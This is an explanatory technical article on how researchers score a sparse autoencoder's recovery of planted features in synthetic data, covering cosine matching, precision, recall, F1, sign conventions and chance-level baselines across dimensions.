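# Precision, recall and cosine cutoffs in scoring how many planted features a sparse dictionary recovers

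## Planted features and what it means to recover one

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites each vector of a larger network's internal activity as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Researchers hope that each direction corresponds to one concept that the larger network uses. Nobody has the correct list for a real network, so researchers also test SAEs on artificial data, which they build from directions of their own choosing, and count how many of those directions appear among the learned ones. Papers usually report the percentage of features recovered, which depends on both the SAE and how the researcher scores near misses.

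### More features than dimensions

Each layer of a neural network turns an input into a vector, a list of numbers with one for each neuron. The vector is a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) work from the hypothesis that a feature (a property of the input, such as the presence of a dog snout in an image) has its own direction in this space. When several features are present, the vector is the sum of their directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature.

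A space with d dimensions holds at most d directions at right angles to one another. It holds far more directions that are nearly at right angles, and their number grows exponentially with d. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues showed this in tiny networks that had to pass five features through two dimensions. When the features were almost always present, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

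This packing causes interference. Because the directions overlap, one active feature looks like slight activity in its neighbours. The interference stays tolerable as long as few features are active at once, which is usually the case when features are rare.

It is less certain how far real networks follow this picture. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear what to generalise from their toy models, and *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes that some meaningful features have a more complicated geometry than a single direction. Artificial data avoid this question because the experimenter makes every feature a single direction.

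### Building the data

The experimenter starts by choosing N directions of unit length in d dimensions, usually at random and with N larger than d. These are the planted features, or true features, f₁ to f_N. Each data vector is then

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i f_i$$

where c_i is the amount of feature i in that sample, and nearly all the amounts are zero. To make one sample, a program decides which features are on, draws a strength for each of those, and adds up the scaled directions. Some generators also add the same constant offset to every sample. The program can keep a record of the amounts, so the experimenter knows the true directions and also which of them were present in each sample.

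Three features in two dimensions show why the reverse problem is hard. Suppose they are evenly spaced around a circle, with f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (−0.5, 0.866) and f₃ = (−0.5, −0.866). The amounts (2, 1, 0) give the point x = (1.5, 0.866). But the three directions sum to zero, so the amounts (3, 2, 1) and (4, 3, 2) give the same point. The true answer can be identified only by preferring few nonzero amounts, and the same is true in high dimensions. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports theory and synthetic experiments in which SAEs generally fall short of full recovery unless the true features are extremely sparse.

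Actual experiments are much larger and vary in difficulty. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) packs four features into each dimension and makes some features fire only when a "parent" feature does. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) let features fire independently but pack 32 into each dimension. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), a public benchmark, combines parent and child features, correlated firing and large differences in how often features fire.

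| Work | Planted features (N) | Dimensions (d) | Features per dimension | Active per sample | Learned directions (M) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plascencia | 256 | 64 | 4 | 8 or fewer | 256 or 512 |
| Korznikov and colleagues | 3,200 | 100 | 32 | 20 | 3,200 |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | 16,384 | 768 | about 21 | 34 | 4,096 |

### What a sparse autoencoder learns

An SAE has two halves. The encoder takes in a data vector x and computes M numbers, the activations:

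$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W(x - b) + b'\big)$$

Here W is a matrix of learned weights, b and b′ are learned offsets, and ReLU is the operation that replaces every negative number with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the input from those activations:

$$\hat{x} = \sum_{j=1}^{M} a_j w_j + b$$

Each of the M units is a latent. Latent j has an activation a_j, which changes from input to input, and a decoder direction w_j, which stays fixed once training ends. The decoder formula has the same form as the generator, with w_j in place of a planted feature and a_j in place of its amount. If the SAE has succeeded, the decoder directions w_j are the planted features f_i.

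Training adjusts the weights to make the squared error between x and x̂ small while keeping most activations at zero. The classic method adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the activations. A newer variant, TopK, keeps the k largest activations on each input and discards the rest. The objective doesn't include the planted directions, so recovering them is a by-product of training. Conjecture, an AI safety company, ran an early test in 2022 with twice as many features as dimensions. Its researchers had thought that an SAE might reconstruct the data well using the wrong directions, and they were slightly surprised when the learned directions came close to the planted ones over a fairly broad range of penalties. In a smaller experiment, *Toy models of feature absorption in SAEs* shows the ideal outcome, in which the features fire independently, the SAE learns one latent per feature, and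 the decoder directions match the planted ones perfectly.

### Why good reconstruction is not enough

The worry at Conjecture was reasonable, though. In the earlier example of three features in the plane, an SAE with four latents pointing right, up, left and down could rebuild every point exactly, using at most two latents at a time. Yet only the right-pointing direction is a planted feature.

The sparsity penalty is not always lower for the planted directions than for the four compass directions. A sample that contains only f₂ needs 1 unit of activation with the planted directions and 1.37 with the compass directions, so the penalty is lower with the planted ones. But the sample with amounts (2, 1, 0) needs 3 units with the planted directions and only 2.37 with the compass directions. If features often fire together, the penalty can therefore push training towards the wrong directions.

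Trained SAEs sometimes reconstruct their data well but recover few of the planted features. Conjecture found low reconstruction error alongside poor recovery when the sparsity penalty was too weak. Korznikov and colleagues trained a popular type of SAE, BatchTopK, that explained about 67% of the variance in their data, which would normally be considered reasonably strong. But only 3 of the 3,200 planted features had a cosine above 0.8 with any learned direction. A TopK SAE trained on the same data recovered 99.9% of the features.

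Nobody could have told those two SAEs apart in this way on a real language model, because the features of a trained network are usually unknown. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs on the activity of a one-layer language model. They looked for a simple number to measure whether the method was working, as test error does elsewhere in machine learning, but found nothing satisfactory.

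Synthetic results support only narrower conclusions about real networks. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, point out that such comparisons establish recovery only for the chosen generator. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso emphasize failure, arguing that an SAE design that cannot find features when every feature is a direction by construction has little hope on a real model. That emphasis seems right, because failure on easy data is informative if the training was sound, while success leaves open whether real activity resembles the data.

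### Comparing by angle

Even a perfect SAE does not return the planted features in a form that an experimenter can check off line by line. The order of the latents is arbitrary. Shuffle them, along with their weights, and the output stays the same, so planted feature 1 may come back as latent 802. Length is arbitrary too, because doubling a decoder direction and halving its activation changes nothing in the sum. Many researchers fix every decoder direction at length one for this reason. What remains is the angle between a learned direction and a planted one, and the standard measure of that is the cosine:

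$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The numerator is the dot product (the sum of the products of matching coordinates), and the denominator is the product of the two lengths. Two vectors that point the same way have a cosine of 1, perpendicular vectors have 0, and opposite vectors have −1. Suppose an SAE has learned the direction (3, 1). Its dot product with f₁ = (1, 0) is 3 and its length is √10, so the cosine is 3/√10, or about 0.95, an angle of about 18 degrees. The direction (6, 2) has the same cosine with f₁. Both directions have a cosine of about −0.20 with f₂.

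Since the experimenter does not know in advance which latent belongs to which feature, the usual procedure is to compute all the cosines, N times M of them, and arrange them in a table. For the four compass latents the cosine table looks like this:

| | right (1, 0) | up (0, 1) | left (−1, 0) | down (0, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 1.00 | 0.00 | −1.00 | 0.00 |
| f₂ | −0.50 | 0.87 | 0.50 | −0.87 |
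| f₃ | −0.50 | −0.87 | 0.50 | 0.87 |

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) describes the common practice of ignoring the cosine's sign, so that −1 counts as a perfect match. Korznikov and colleagues keep the sign. Ignoring it makes sense where amounts can be negative, since flipping both the direction and the amount leaves their product unchanged, but SAE activations cannot be negative. In the table above, a scorer who ignores signs would credit the left-pointing latent with recovering f₁, although that latent is inactive whenever f₁ appears alone.

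### Recovery as detection

The experimenter can use the table to score the SAE as a detector, with the planted features as the targets and the latents as the guesses. A planted feature is a hit if some latent matches it and a miss if none does. A latent that matches no planted feature is a false alarm. Recall is the share of planted features that at least one latent matches, and precision is the share of latents that match at least one planted feature.

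Precision and recall come from the general study of classifiers. *Evaluation Evaluation a Monte Carlo study* (2015) explains that neither counts true negatives, the cases that a detector correctly rejects. That suits dictionaries well, because a true negative here would be a direction that nobody planted and no latent points to, and there are infinitely many of those.

SAE papers do not always use "precision" and "recall" in these senses. Bal's "recovery precision" is the share of true features that have a match, which is recall as defined here. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use precision and recall to measure whether a latent fires on the same samples as the feature it best matches.

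Counting recovered directions is older than SAEs. Signal processing researchers had long built algorithms that learn a "dictionary" of "atoms" from data, and tested these algorithms on dictionaries they had made up. *Dictionary learning under global sparsity constraint* (2012) finds the learned atom closest to each true atom and counts a success if the gap is small enough. The share of successes is its "dictionary recovery rate". *$\ell_1$-K-SVD* (2014) uses the same kind of count to compare algorithms. With 200 training examples, its new method recovered 40% of the atoms, while two rival methods each recovered less than 20%.

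A percentage of this kind depends on three decisions made by the person scoring the SAE. The most visible is the cutoff τ, the minimum cosine at which a feature and a latent count as a match. In the compass table with its signs kept, the SAE recovers one of the three planted features at a cutoff of 0.9, and three of its four latents are false alarms. At a cutoff of 0.85, the same SAE recovers all three features with one false alarm.

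The rule for credit also matters when two latents point at the same feature or one latent lies close to two features. An experimenter can accept every pair above the cutoff, or allow each latent and each feature only one partner. Plascencia requires separate partners. Korznikov and colleagues match each feature to its nearest latent, even if two features share it. Others match one to one but use no cutoff. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report the average cosine of the matched pairs, and *Beyond SAEs* (2026) also scores the pairs by cosine.

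The experimenter also has to choose what to count. Bal used a toy network with 32 features and 8 dimensions. The network dropped ten of the features during its own training, so Bal scored SAEs on the remaining 22, and the best one matched them all. Those 22 matches are 100% of the features the network kept but 69% of the original 32. Plascencia asked whether each of 200 trained SAEs had recovered its entire dictionary of 256 features, and none had. Feature by feature, the same SAEs made 215 of 51,200 possible matches, or 0.42%.

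## Computing precision and recall from the cosine table

Recall and precision are both calculated by counting from the same table of cosines. A small made-up example shows each step. It has four planted features, A, B, C and D, all at right angles to one another, and an SAE with six latents, u₁ to u₆.

### From directions to best cosines

The experimenter first divides every planted feature and every decoder direction by its length, so that all have length one. Many SAEs keep their decoder directions at length one throughout training, so this step leaves those directions unchanged. Where lengths vary, skipping the step can inflate the scores. For example, the direction (2, 2) has a dot product of 2 with the feature (1, 0), which would pass any cutoff, but their cosine is only 0.71.

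Next, the dot product of every feature with every latent gives the cosine table S, which has N rows and M columns. Entry S_ij is the cosine between feature i and latent j. The example's table has 24 entries. The last column holds the largest value in each row, and the last row holds the largest value in each column.

| | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | u₄ | u₅ | u₆ | Largest in row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
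| A | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0 | 0 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.97 |
| B | 0 | 0.20 | 0.88 | 0 | 0 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.71 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Largest in column | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.35 | 0.93 | |

None of the six latents lies entirely within the space that the four features span. Because the features are perpendicular, the squares of a latent's four cosines add up to the share of its squared length that lies in that space. That share is 94% for u₁ and 12% for u₅.

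The largest values are all that the scores need. In symbols,

$$r_i = \max_j S_{ij}, \qquad g_j = \max_i S_{ij}$$

so r_i is the best cosine that any latent reaches with feature i, and g_j is the best cosine that latent j reaches with any feature. The two lists are not interchangeable. The feature closest to u₃ is B, but the latent closest to B is u₆. *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, which compares SAEs with each other instead of with planted features, points out the same asymmetry. Looking up the nearest partner of each latent in an SAE of 1,536 latents gives 1,536 numbers, while starting from an SAE of 768 latents gives 768.

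The cosine table for the SynthSAEBench benchmark, with 16,384 features and 4,096 latents, has about 67 million entries. A program can compute the table a block of rows at a time and keep only the largest values so far, so it doesn't have to store every entry.

### The formulas

Under the any-match rule, every pair at or above the cutoff τ counts as a match. Recall is then the share of features whose best cosine reaches τ, and precision is the share of latents whose best cosine reaches it:

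$$\text{recall} = \frac{\#\{i : r_i \ge \tau\}}{N}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\#\{j : g_j \ge \tau\}}{M}$$

The symbol # stands for "the number of". The F1 score combines the two into one number, their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. If both are zero, F1 is usually set to zero.

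In the example at τ = 0.9, only A and B of the four planted features reach the cutoff, so recall is 2/4. Three of the six latents (u₁, u₂ and u₆) reach it, so precision is 3/6. F1 is 0.5. These values hold only for this cutoff; at 0.85, u₃ would also pass.

The numerator is two features for recall and three latents for precision, because u₁ and u₂ both match A. *Retrieval Evaluation*, by Baeza-Yates and Ribeiro-Neto, gives the textbook definitions for document search, where recall is the share of relevant documents that the search returned and precision is the share of returned documents that are relevant. Under those definitions, both numerators count the same documents.

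The difference matters for anyone who uses the common shortcut for F1, which is twice the true positives divided by twice the true positives plus all the errors. The example has five errors but no single number of true positives. Putting in the two matched features gives 0.44, and putting in the three matching latents gives 0.55. It is safer to compute precision and recall first and combine them afterwards. (A one-to-one rule would restore a shared numerator.)

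Recall divides by the number of planted features, and precision divides by the number of latents, including dead ones unless the experimenter removes them. By contrast, the average cosine that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compute from the same table covers only the pairs in their one-to-one matching, and there can be no more pairs than the smaller of N and M. An SAE with the 4,096 latents they recommend could score 1.0 while the other 12,288 planted features were unmatched.

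Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also report "feature uniqueness". They find the nearest feature to each latent, count how many different features appear, and divide by M. The example also scores 3/6 on this measure, but only by coincidence. The count includes C, whose nearest latent has a cosine of only 0.71, while u₁ and u₂ together add one to the count.

An F1 score in an SAE paper often measures when latents fire rather than which directions the dictionary learned. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) defines two kinds of recovery. A direction counts as recovered if its cosine with some learned direction exceeds a cutoff. An activation counts as recovered if some latent fires on nearly the same inputs as the feature, and the paper measures this agreement with F1. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) also separates the two, using an average cosine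 for directions and F1 for firing. To interpret "F1 = 0.8", a reader needs to know whether the researchers scored directions or firing.

### Misses, false alarms and the absence of true negatives

At 0.9 the example has two misses, the features C and D, and three false alarms, the latents u₃, u₄ and u₅.

The three false alarms have different causes. u₃ is 28 degrees from B, just outside the cutoff of about 26 degrees. u₄ is almost halfway between C and D, which is why both features are missed. u₅ is 70 degrees from A, its nearest feature, and points mostly outside the span of the planted features. Each counts as one wrong latent in the precision score, so an experimenter has to go back to the table to find out what went wrong.

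True negatives can't be counted, because infinitely many directions were neither planted nor learned. Object detection in images has the same problem. *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (2022) describes a scheme in which a program draws boxes around the objects it finds, and a box is correct if its centre lies within a set distance of a real object's centre. The scheme leaves out true negatives because there are infinitely many boxes the program was right not to draw.

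Accuracy and the false positive rate are not useful here because both depend on true negatives. Counting the cells of the cosine table below the cutoff as true negatives would not solve this. Nothing in the data determines which latent should go with which feature, so a cell has no correct answer of its own. The cells below the cutoff would also far outnumber the matches. Korznikov and colleagues' table has 3,200 rows and 3,200 columns, or about 10.2 million cells. At a high cutoff, a perfect SAE would have 3,200 matches, one per feature, and an SAE with no matches would agree with it in 99.97% of the cells.

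### Signed or absolute cosine

The formulas above keep the cosine's sign. A scorer who ignores it replaces S_ij with its absolute value.

The absolute cosine comes from older work on dictionary learning, where it was correct. Mukherjee, Basu and Seelamantula (2014), in *ℓ1-K-SVD*, drew the amounts of their planted atoms from a bell curve centred on zero, so about half were negative, and their algorithm could learn negative amounts too. It was therefore impossible to tell, however much data there was, whether an atom f or its reverse −f was the "true" direction. They counted an atom as recovered if the absolute cosine exceeded 0.99. *Dictionary Learning from Incomplete Data* (2017) also uses the absolute value.

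Most SAEs cannot use −f in place of f. *AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) showed that three popular designs, ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK, each correspond to one step of a standard sparse coding algorithm that forbids negative activations. Suppose a sample contains 2f and the only available latent points along −f. An activation of 1 adds −f to the reconstruction and increases the error from 2f to 3f. The error is smallest when the activation is zero, so the latent is inactive when the feature is present.

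A learned offset allows one exception. If the decoder's offset already contains f, a latent pointing along −f can cancel that contribution by firing whenever the feature is absent. Because this latent detects absence, it would be active on nearly every sample for a rare feature, which the pressure for sparsity discourages.

Replacing u₅ in the example with a latent whose cosine with C is −0.95 leaves the signed scores unchanged, with a recall of 2/4 and a precision of 3/6. Absolute scoring counts C as recovered and the new latent as correct, which raises recall to 3/4, precision to 4/6 and F1 from 0.5 to 0.71. However, the new latent would be useless for representing C on nonnegative data.

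Papers still differ on whether to keep the sign of the cosine. Plascencia, Korznikov and colleagues, and Peng and colleagues keep it, while Chanin and Garriga-Alonso ignore it. Tajfar and Tajfar (2026) also ignore it in *When can an interpretability claim be trusted?*, where they prove that reordering, rescaling or flipping the learned directions does not change their recovery rate. This is convenient for a proof, but flipping a direction in an ordinary SAE changes what the latent can do, so it should change the score.

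Ignoring the sign is sometimes right, as when latents can have negative activations. Zhu and colleagues' AbsTopK design, for example, keeps the activations with the largest absolute values. In one of their tests on a language model, a single latent was positive for "man" and negative for "woman". Such a latent can represent f by pointing along −f and taking a negative activation.

A planted feature f is harder to score when it occurs in both positive and negative amounts but the SAE's activations are only nonnegative. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes the usual workaround, in which two latents share the feature, one for each sign. Scoring by signed cosine then counts the latent along −f as a false alarm, even though it represents the feature's negative amounts. Scoring by absolute cosine counts both latents as correct, but it also gives full recall to an SAE that learned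 only one of them. The simplest remedy is probably to list f and −f as two planted features and score by signed cosine.

The calculation has to use either signed or absolute cosines throughout. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) defines a "feature recovery rate", which is recall under the any-match rule, using absolute cosines. It also derives a cutoff from the planted features, and this cutoff is supposed to prevent any latent from matching two of them. Tajfar and Tajfar noticed that the derivation uses signed cosines, and they built a counterexample. It has two planted features 150 degrees apart, with a cosine of −0.87, and the formula gives a cutoff of 0.64. A latent pointing along one feature has an absolute cosine of 1 with it and 0.87 with the other, so it counts as having recovered both. If the recovery rate also used signed cosines, the latent would match only the first feature.

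### Decoder or encoder direction

Each latent also has two directions that could go into the table. Its row of encoder weights determines which inputs activate it, and its decoder direction is what it adds to the reconstruction. In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* the two are the same by design, so either gives the same cosines. Elsewhere they usually diverge during training. Plascencia started each encoder as a copy of its decoder and then let training change them separately.

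The decoder is the natural choice for computing recall and precision as defined here, because its formula has the same form as the one that generated the data.

An encoder direction can be ideal for its job and still differ from the feature. Take two planted features 60 degrees apart. An encoder direction that responds to the first and ignores the second has to be perpendicular to the second, and the closest such direction has a cosine of only 0.87 with the first. It would fail a cutoff of 0.9 for doing exactly what an encoder should. (An SAE can also use its offset to suppress weak responses, so real encoders need not lean this far.)

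Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, ran an experiment in which the two choices lead to different conclusions. They planted four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions and trained an SAE with four latents. Feature 1 could fire only when feature 0 did. The SAE learned features 2 and 3 perfectly. For the other two it found a solution that needs only one active latent at a time:

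| | What activates it | What it adds to the reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Latent 0 | feature 0 without feature 1 | feature 0 |
| Latent 1 | feature 1 | feature 0 + feature 1 |

The simplest weights that behave this way have an encoder direction of f₀ − f₁ for latent 0 and f₁ for latent 1. In the decoder table, latent 0 has a cosine of 1 with feature 0, and latent 1 has a cosine of 0.71 with each of features 0 and 1. At a cutoff of 0.9, the SAE has therefore recovered every feature except feature 1. In the encoder table, it has recovered every feature except feature 0. Recall and precision are 3/4 in both cases.

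Even though the decoder matches feature 0 perfectly, latent 0 never fires when feature 1 is present, and a table of decoder directions cannot show this. To find latents that detect a word's first letter in a real language model, Chanin and colleagues selected them by encoder direction, which makes sense because they were asking when a latent fires.

### How each score can rise on its own

Adding a latent to a fixed dictionary never lowers recall, because each feature's best cosine is a maximum over all the latents. In two dimensions, for example, 36 latents placed every 10 degrees around the circle leave every possible feature within 5 degrees of a latent. The best cosine is then at least 0.996, so recall is 100% at a cutoff of 0.99 without any training or data. But with three planted features at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, only 3 of the 36 latents match a feature, so precision is about 8% and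 F1 is 0.15.

Conjecture's early experiments used a score that also ignored every latent that was not the nearest one to some planted feature. Its researchers took each feature's best cosine with any latent and averaged these over the features. They found almost complete recovery with dictionaries from one to eight times as large as the planted set, and the score declined only slowly at larger sizes. It could fall because they trained each dictionary afresh. These results are good evidence that the dictionaries contained the features, but not that a randomly chosen latent would be one of them. If a dictionary eight times as large as the planted set held each feature once and filled the other places with unrelated directions, its recall would be 1, its precision 1/8 and its F1 0.22.

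Removing latents can inflate precision. If we keep only u₁ in the example, precision rises to 1/1 while recall drops to 1/4. Something similar can happen even when nobody uses the planted features to choose which latents to keep. Under certain assumptions about the data, Peng and colleagues prove that a sparse dictionary with too few latents approximately recovers the most common features. A small dictionary can therefore have excellent precision because it covers only the easy features.

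F1 exposes both of these tricks, but not every trick. Adding six exact copies of u₁ to the original example raises precision from 3/6 to 9/12, because all six match A. Recall stays at 2/4, so F1 rises from 0.5 to 0.6 even though the SAE has found no new features.

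## What a cosine cutoff tolerates, and what chance alone produces

A cosine cutoff of 0.9 accepts a latent that points about 26 degrees away from the planted feature, with almost a fifth of its squared length perpendicular to that feature. In a toy model with two dimensions, a direction picked at random passes about one time in seven.

### From a cosine to an amount of contamination

A latent direction w of length one splits into a part along the planted feature f and a part at right angles to it. If the cosine between them is τ, then

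$$w = \tau f + \sqrt{1-\tau^2}\; e$$

where e is a direction of length one, perpendicular to f, that contains everything in the latent other than the feature. The coefficient of f is the cosine itself, and the coefficient of e follows from Pythagoras, since the squares of the two parts must add up to 1.

If a learned direction has cosine τ with a planted feature, the angle between them is the inverse cosine of τ, and a share 1 − τ² of the learned direction's squared length lies outside the feature. The part outside the feature is √(1 − τ²)/τ times as long as the part along it.

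| Cutoff τ | Angle | Squared length outside the feature | Largest ratio of foreign to true part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 45.6° | 51% | 1.02 |
| 0.8 | 36.9° | 36% | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 25.8° | 19% | 0.48 |
| 0.95 | 18.2° | 9.8% | 0.33 |
| 0.99 | 8.1° | 2.0% | 0.14 |

These figures describe the worst latent that each cutoff accepts. At a cutoff of 0.7, that latent contains slightly more of something else than of the feature, so even an equal mixture of two perpendicular features (cosine 0.71 with each) passes.

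The ratio falls slowly as the cutoff rises. Raising the cutoff from 0.9 to 0.95 halves the squared length outside the feature but cuts the ratio by only a third. To keep the ratio below some value q, an experimenter needs a cutoff of 1/√(1 + q²). A ratio of 0.25 requires a cutoff of 0.970, and a ratio of 0.1 requires 0.995.

The third column also relates to reconstruction error. Suppose a sample contains only the feature f, in amount c. If a latent with cosine τ to f works alone, its best activation is cτ, which leaves a squared error of c²(1 − τ²). At a cosine of 0.9, the latent misses 19% of the feature's squared length, which other latents have to reconstruct.

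The cosine with f doesn't show what the foreign part consists of. At a cosine of 0.9, the foreign part could be one other planted feature whose cosine with the latent is 0.44, 19 perpendicular features with a cosine of 0.10 each, or directions that no feature uses. The latent's column in the cosine table distinguishes these cases.

When planted features overlap, a cutoff allows slightly more contamination than the table shows. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report that in the SynthSAEBench data, the absolute cosine between a planted feature and its nearest neighbour averages about 0.15. Suppose a latent points along f + qg, where the cosine between f and g is +0.15. Because g has a component along f, the latent passes a cutoff of 0.9 with q as high as 0.53, compared with 0.48 for perpendicular features. If the cosine between f and g is 0.3, q can reach 0.60.

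### How often a random direction passes

A match is evidence of learning only if a direction chosen without knowledge of the feature would be unlikely to produce it. The directions that pass the cutoff form a spherical cap, a round patch centred on f on the surface of the unit sphere. If a latent's direction is drawn uniformly at random in d dimensions, its chance of passing is the fraction of the surface that the cap covers.

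In two dimensions, the angle between a random direction and f is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 180 degrees, so the chance that it falls within 25.8 degrees is 25.8/180, or 14%. In three dimensions, the chance is (1 − τ)/2, or 5%. *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) gives the general rule that in d dimensions the probability density of the angle θ is proportional to (sin θ)^(d−2). As d grows, nearly all random directions therefore lie close to 90 degrees from f.

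Adding up the density over the cap gives the exact chance:

$$P(\cos \ge \tau) = \tfrac{1}{2}\, I_{1-\tau^2}\!\left(\tfrac{d-1}{2}, \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

Here I is the regularised incomplete beta function, which standard statistics software can compute. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026), a study of text search systems, states the formula without the factor of one half, because it also counts cosines below −τ. An experimenter who ignores the cosine's sign should also drop the factor, which doubles every chance level.

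A simpler expression gives an upper limit:

$$P(\cos \ge \tau) \le e^{-d\tau^2/2}$$

Ball's *An Elementary Introduction to Modern Convex Geometry* gives a short proof of the bound for cosines up to about 0.71. Joining the cap to the centre of the ball makes a cone that fits inside a smaller ball of radius √(1 − τ²). Volume scales with the dth power of the radius, so the cone fills at most (1 − τ²)^(d/2) of the original ball, which is never more than exp(−dτ²/2). The bound also holds for higher cosines, but this argument doesn't cover them.

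The table below compares the exact chance with the limit at a signed cutoff of 0.9. The last column gives the number of random latents needed for an even chance that at least one matches a given feature.

| Dimensions | Exact chance per latent | Upper limit | Random latents for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14% | 44% | 5 |
| 3 | 5% | 30% | 14 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 13% | 95 |
| 8 | 0.05% | 4% | 1,500 |
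| 16 | 0.00004% | 0.2% | 1.6 million |
| 64 | about 10⁻²⁴ | about 10⁻¹¹ | about 10²⁴ |

The simple limit is far too high in small spaces, so the exact formula is the better choice there. *Optimal Linear Discriminators For The Discrete Choice Model In Growing Dimensions* (2019) quotes a sharper limit, (1 − τ²)^((d−1)/2) / (2τ√d), which applies when τ is at least √(2/d). At a cutoff of 0.9, this sharper limit is within about 25% of the exact value in both 3 and 64 dimensions.

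In high dimensions, even the crude limit is enough to show that a chance match is very unlikely. Korznikov and colleagues applied it to an SAE with 73,728 latents in 2,304 dimensions, where they kept each decoder direction at a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The chance that an arbitrary feature lay within the range allowed to a given latent was below 10⁻³²⁰. Multiplying by the number of latents put the chance for at least one of them below about 10⁻³¹⁵.

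The BatchTopK SAE in the synthetic test matched only three features at a cutoff of 0.8, but it must have learned those three in training. In 100 dimensions, a random direction passes that cutoff with a probability of roughly 5 × 10⁻²⁴, so the expected number of chance matches is effectively zero even across the whole cosine table.

### Why low-dimensional toy models need a chance correction

Chance matches are common in toy models with two or three dimensions, which are popular because people can plot them. If one random latent in two dimensions matches a given feature 14.4% of the time, at least one of five matches it with probability 1 − (1 − 0.144)⁵, or about 54%. In three dimensions, at least one of 20 random latents matches a given feature about 64% of the time. If the scorer ignores the cosine's sign, the chances of at least one match rise to 82% and 88%.

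Elhage and colleagues found a pentagon of five features spaced 72 degrees apart in a plane. At a cutoff of 0.9, five random latents in that plane would have an expected recall of 54%. Their expected precision would be 72%, because that share of the circle lies within the cutoff of a feature. About 15% of random dictionaries would match at least four of the five features, and 0.7% would match all five.

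Independent random latents are also too weak a comparison for an SAE. Training can spread latents around the plane, because a dictionary needs to cover every direction in which the data vary. Suppose an SAE learned five evenly spaced directions, with the whole set rotated by a random angle. Every latent would then miss its nearest feature by the same angle, anywhere from 0 to 36 degrees. Since the cutoff allows 25.8 degrees, this dictionary would score 100% on both recall and precision 72% of the time. Even at a cutoff of 0.99, it would do so 23% of the time. A single run with perfect recovery is therefore weak evidence in this setting, and an experimenter needs repeated runs that converge on the same planted directions.

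Placing the features at random makes the problem worse. Among five random directions in a plane, the closest pair is typically about 11 degrees apart. In 83% of such draws, at least two planted features lie within 25.8 degrees of each other, so a latent that matches one of them exactly also passes a cosine cutoff of 0.9 for the other.

One correction is to subtract the chance level and rescale:

$$\text{corrected recall} = \frac{R - R_0}{1 - R_0}$$

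R is the observed recall and R₀ is the expected recall of a dictionary built without information about the features. A score of 0 means recovery no better than chance, and 1 still means full recovery. For the pentagon, an observed recall of 80% becomes 57% when compared with five random latents, but only 29% when compared with five evenly spaced latents, whose expected recall is 72%. Reporting R₀ beside the raw score would work nearly as well and would let readers judge the choice of comparison.

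The chance of a random match should be calculated from the number of dimensions the data fill. In the absorption experiment by Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, for example, the data vary in only four of the 50 dimensions, and pointing a latent outside that subspace does not improve reconstruction. Within the subspace, a random direction passes a cutoff of 0.9 about 1.9% of the time, so at least one of four random latents would match a given feature about 7% of the time. That is too low to cast doubt on their result, but far higher than the chance level for 50 dimensions.

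### The best cosine that random latents reach

Outside toy models, chance matters less for the cutoff than for average cosines, which some papers report instead of a recovery rate. A random dictionary scores above zero on such an average because each feature's best cosine is the largest of M values.

A rough estimate of this floor comes from the upper limit above. Among M random latents, the expected number that reach a cosine of τ with a given feature is at most M exp(−dτ²/2). Setting this equal to one and solving for τ gives

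$$\tau_{\text{floor}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln M}{d}}$$

The estimate is too high because it starts from an upper limit. The exact cap formula gives the median best cosine, which is somewhat lower.

| Set-up | Dimensions (d) | Latents (M) | Rough floor | Median best cosine of random latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plascencia | 64 | 256 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| Korznikov and colleagues | 100 | 3,200 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
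| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | 768 | 4,096 | 0.15 | 0.13 |

The floor depends mostly on the dimension, because the number of latents, M, appears inside a logarithm. Doubling Plascencia's dictionary to 512 latents would raise the rough floor from 0.42 to 0.44, while keeping 256 latents but moving to 768 dimensions would lower it to 0.12.

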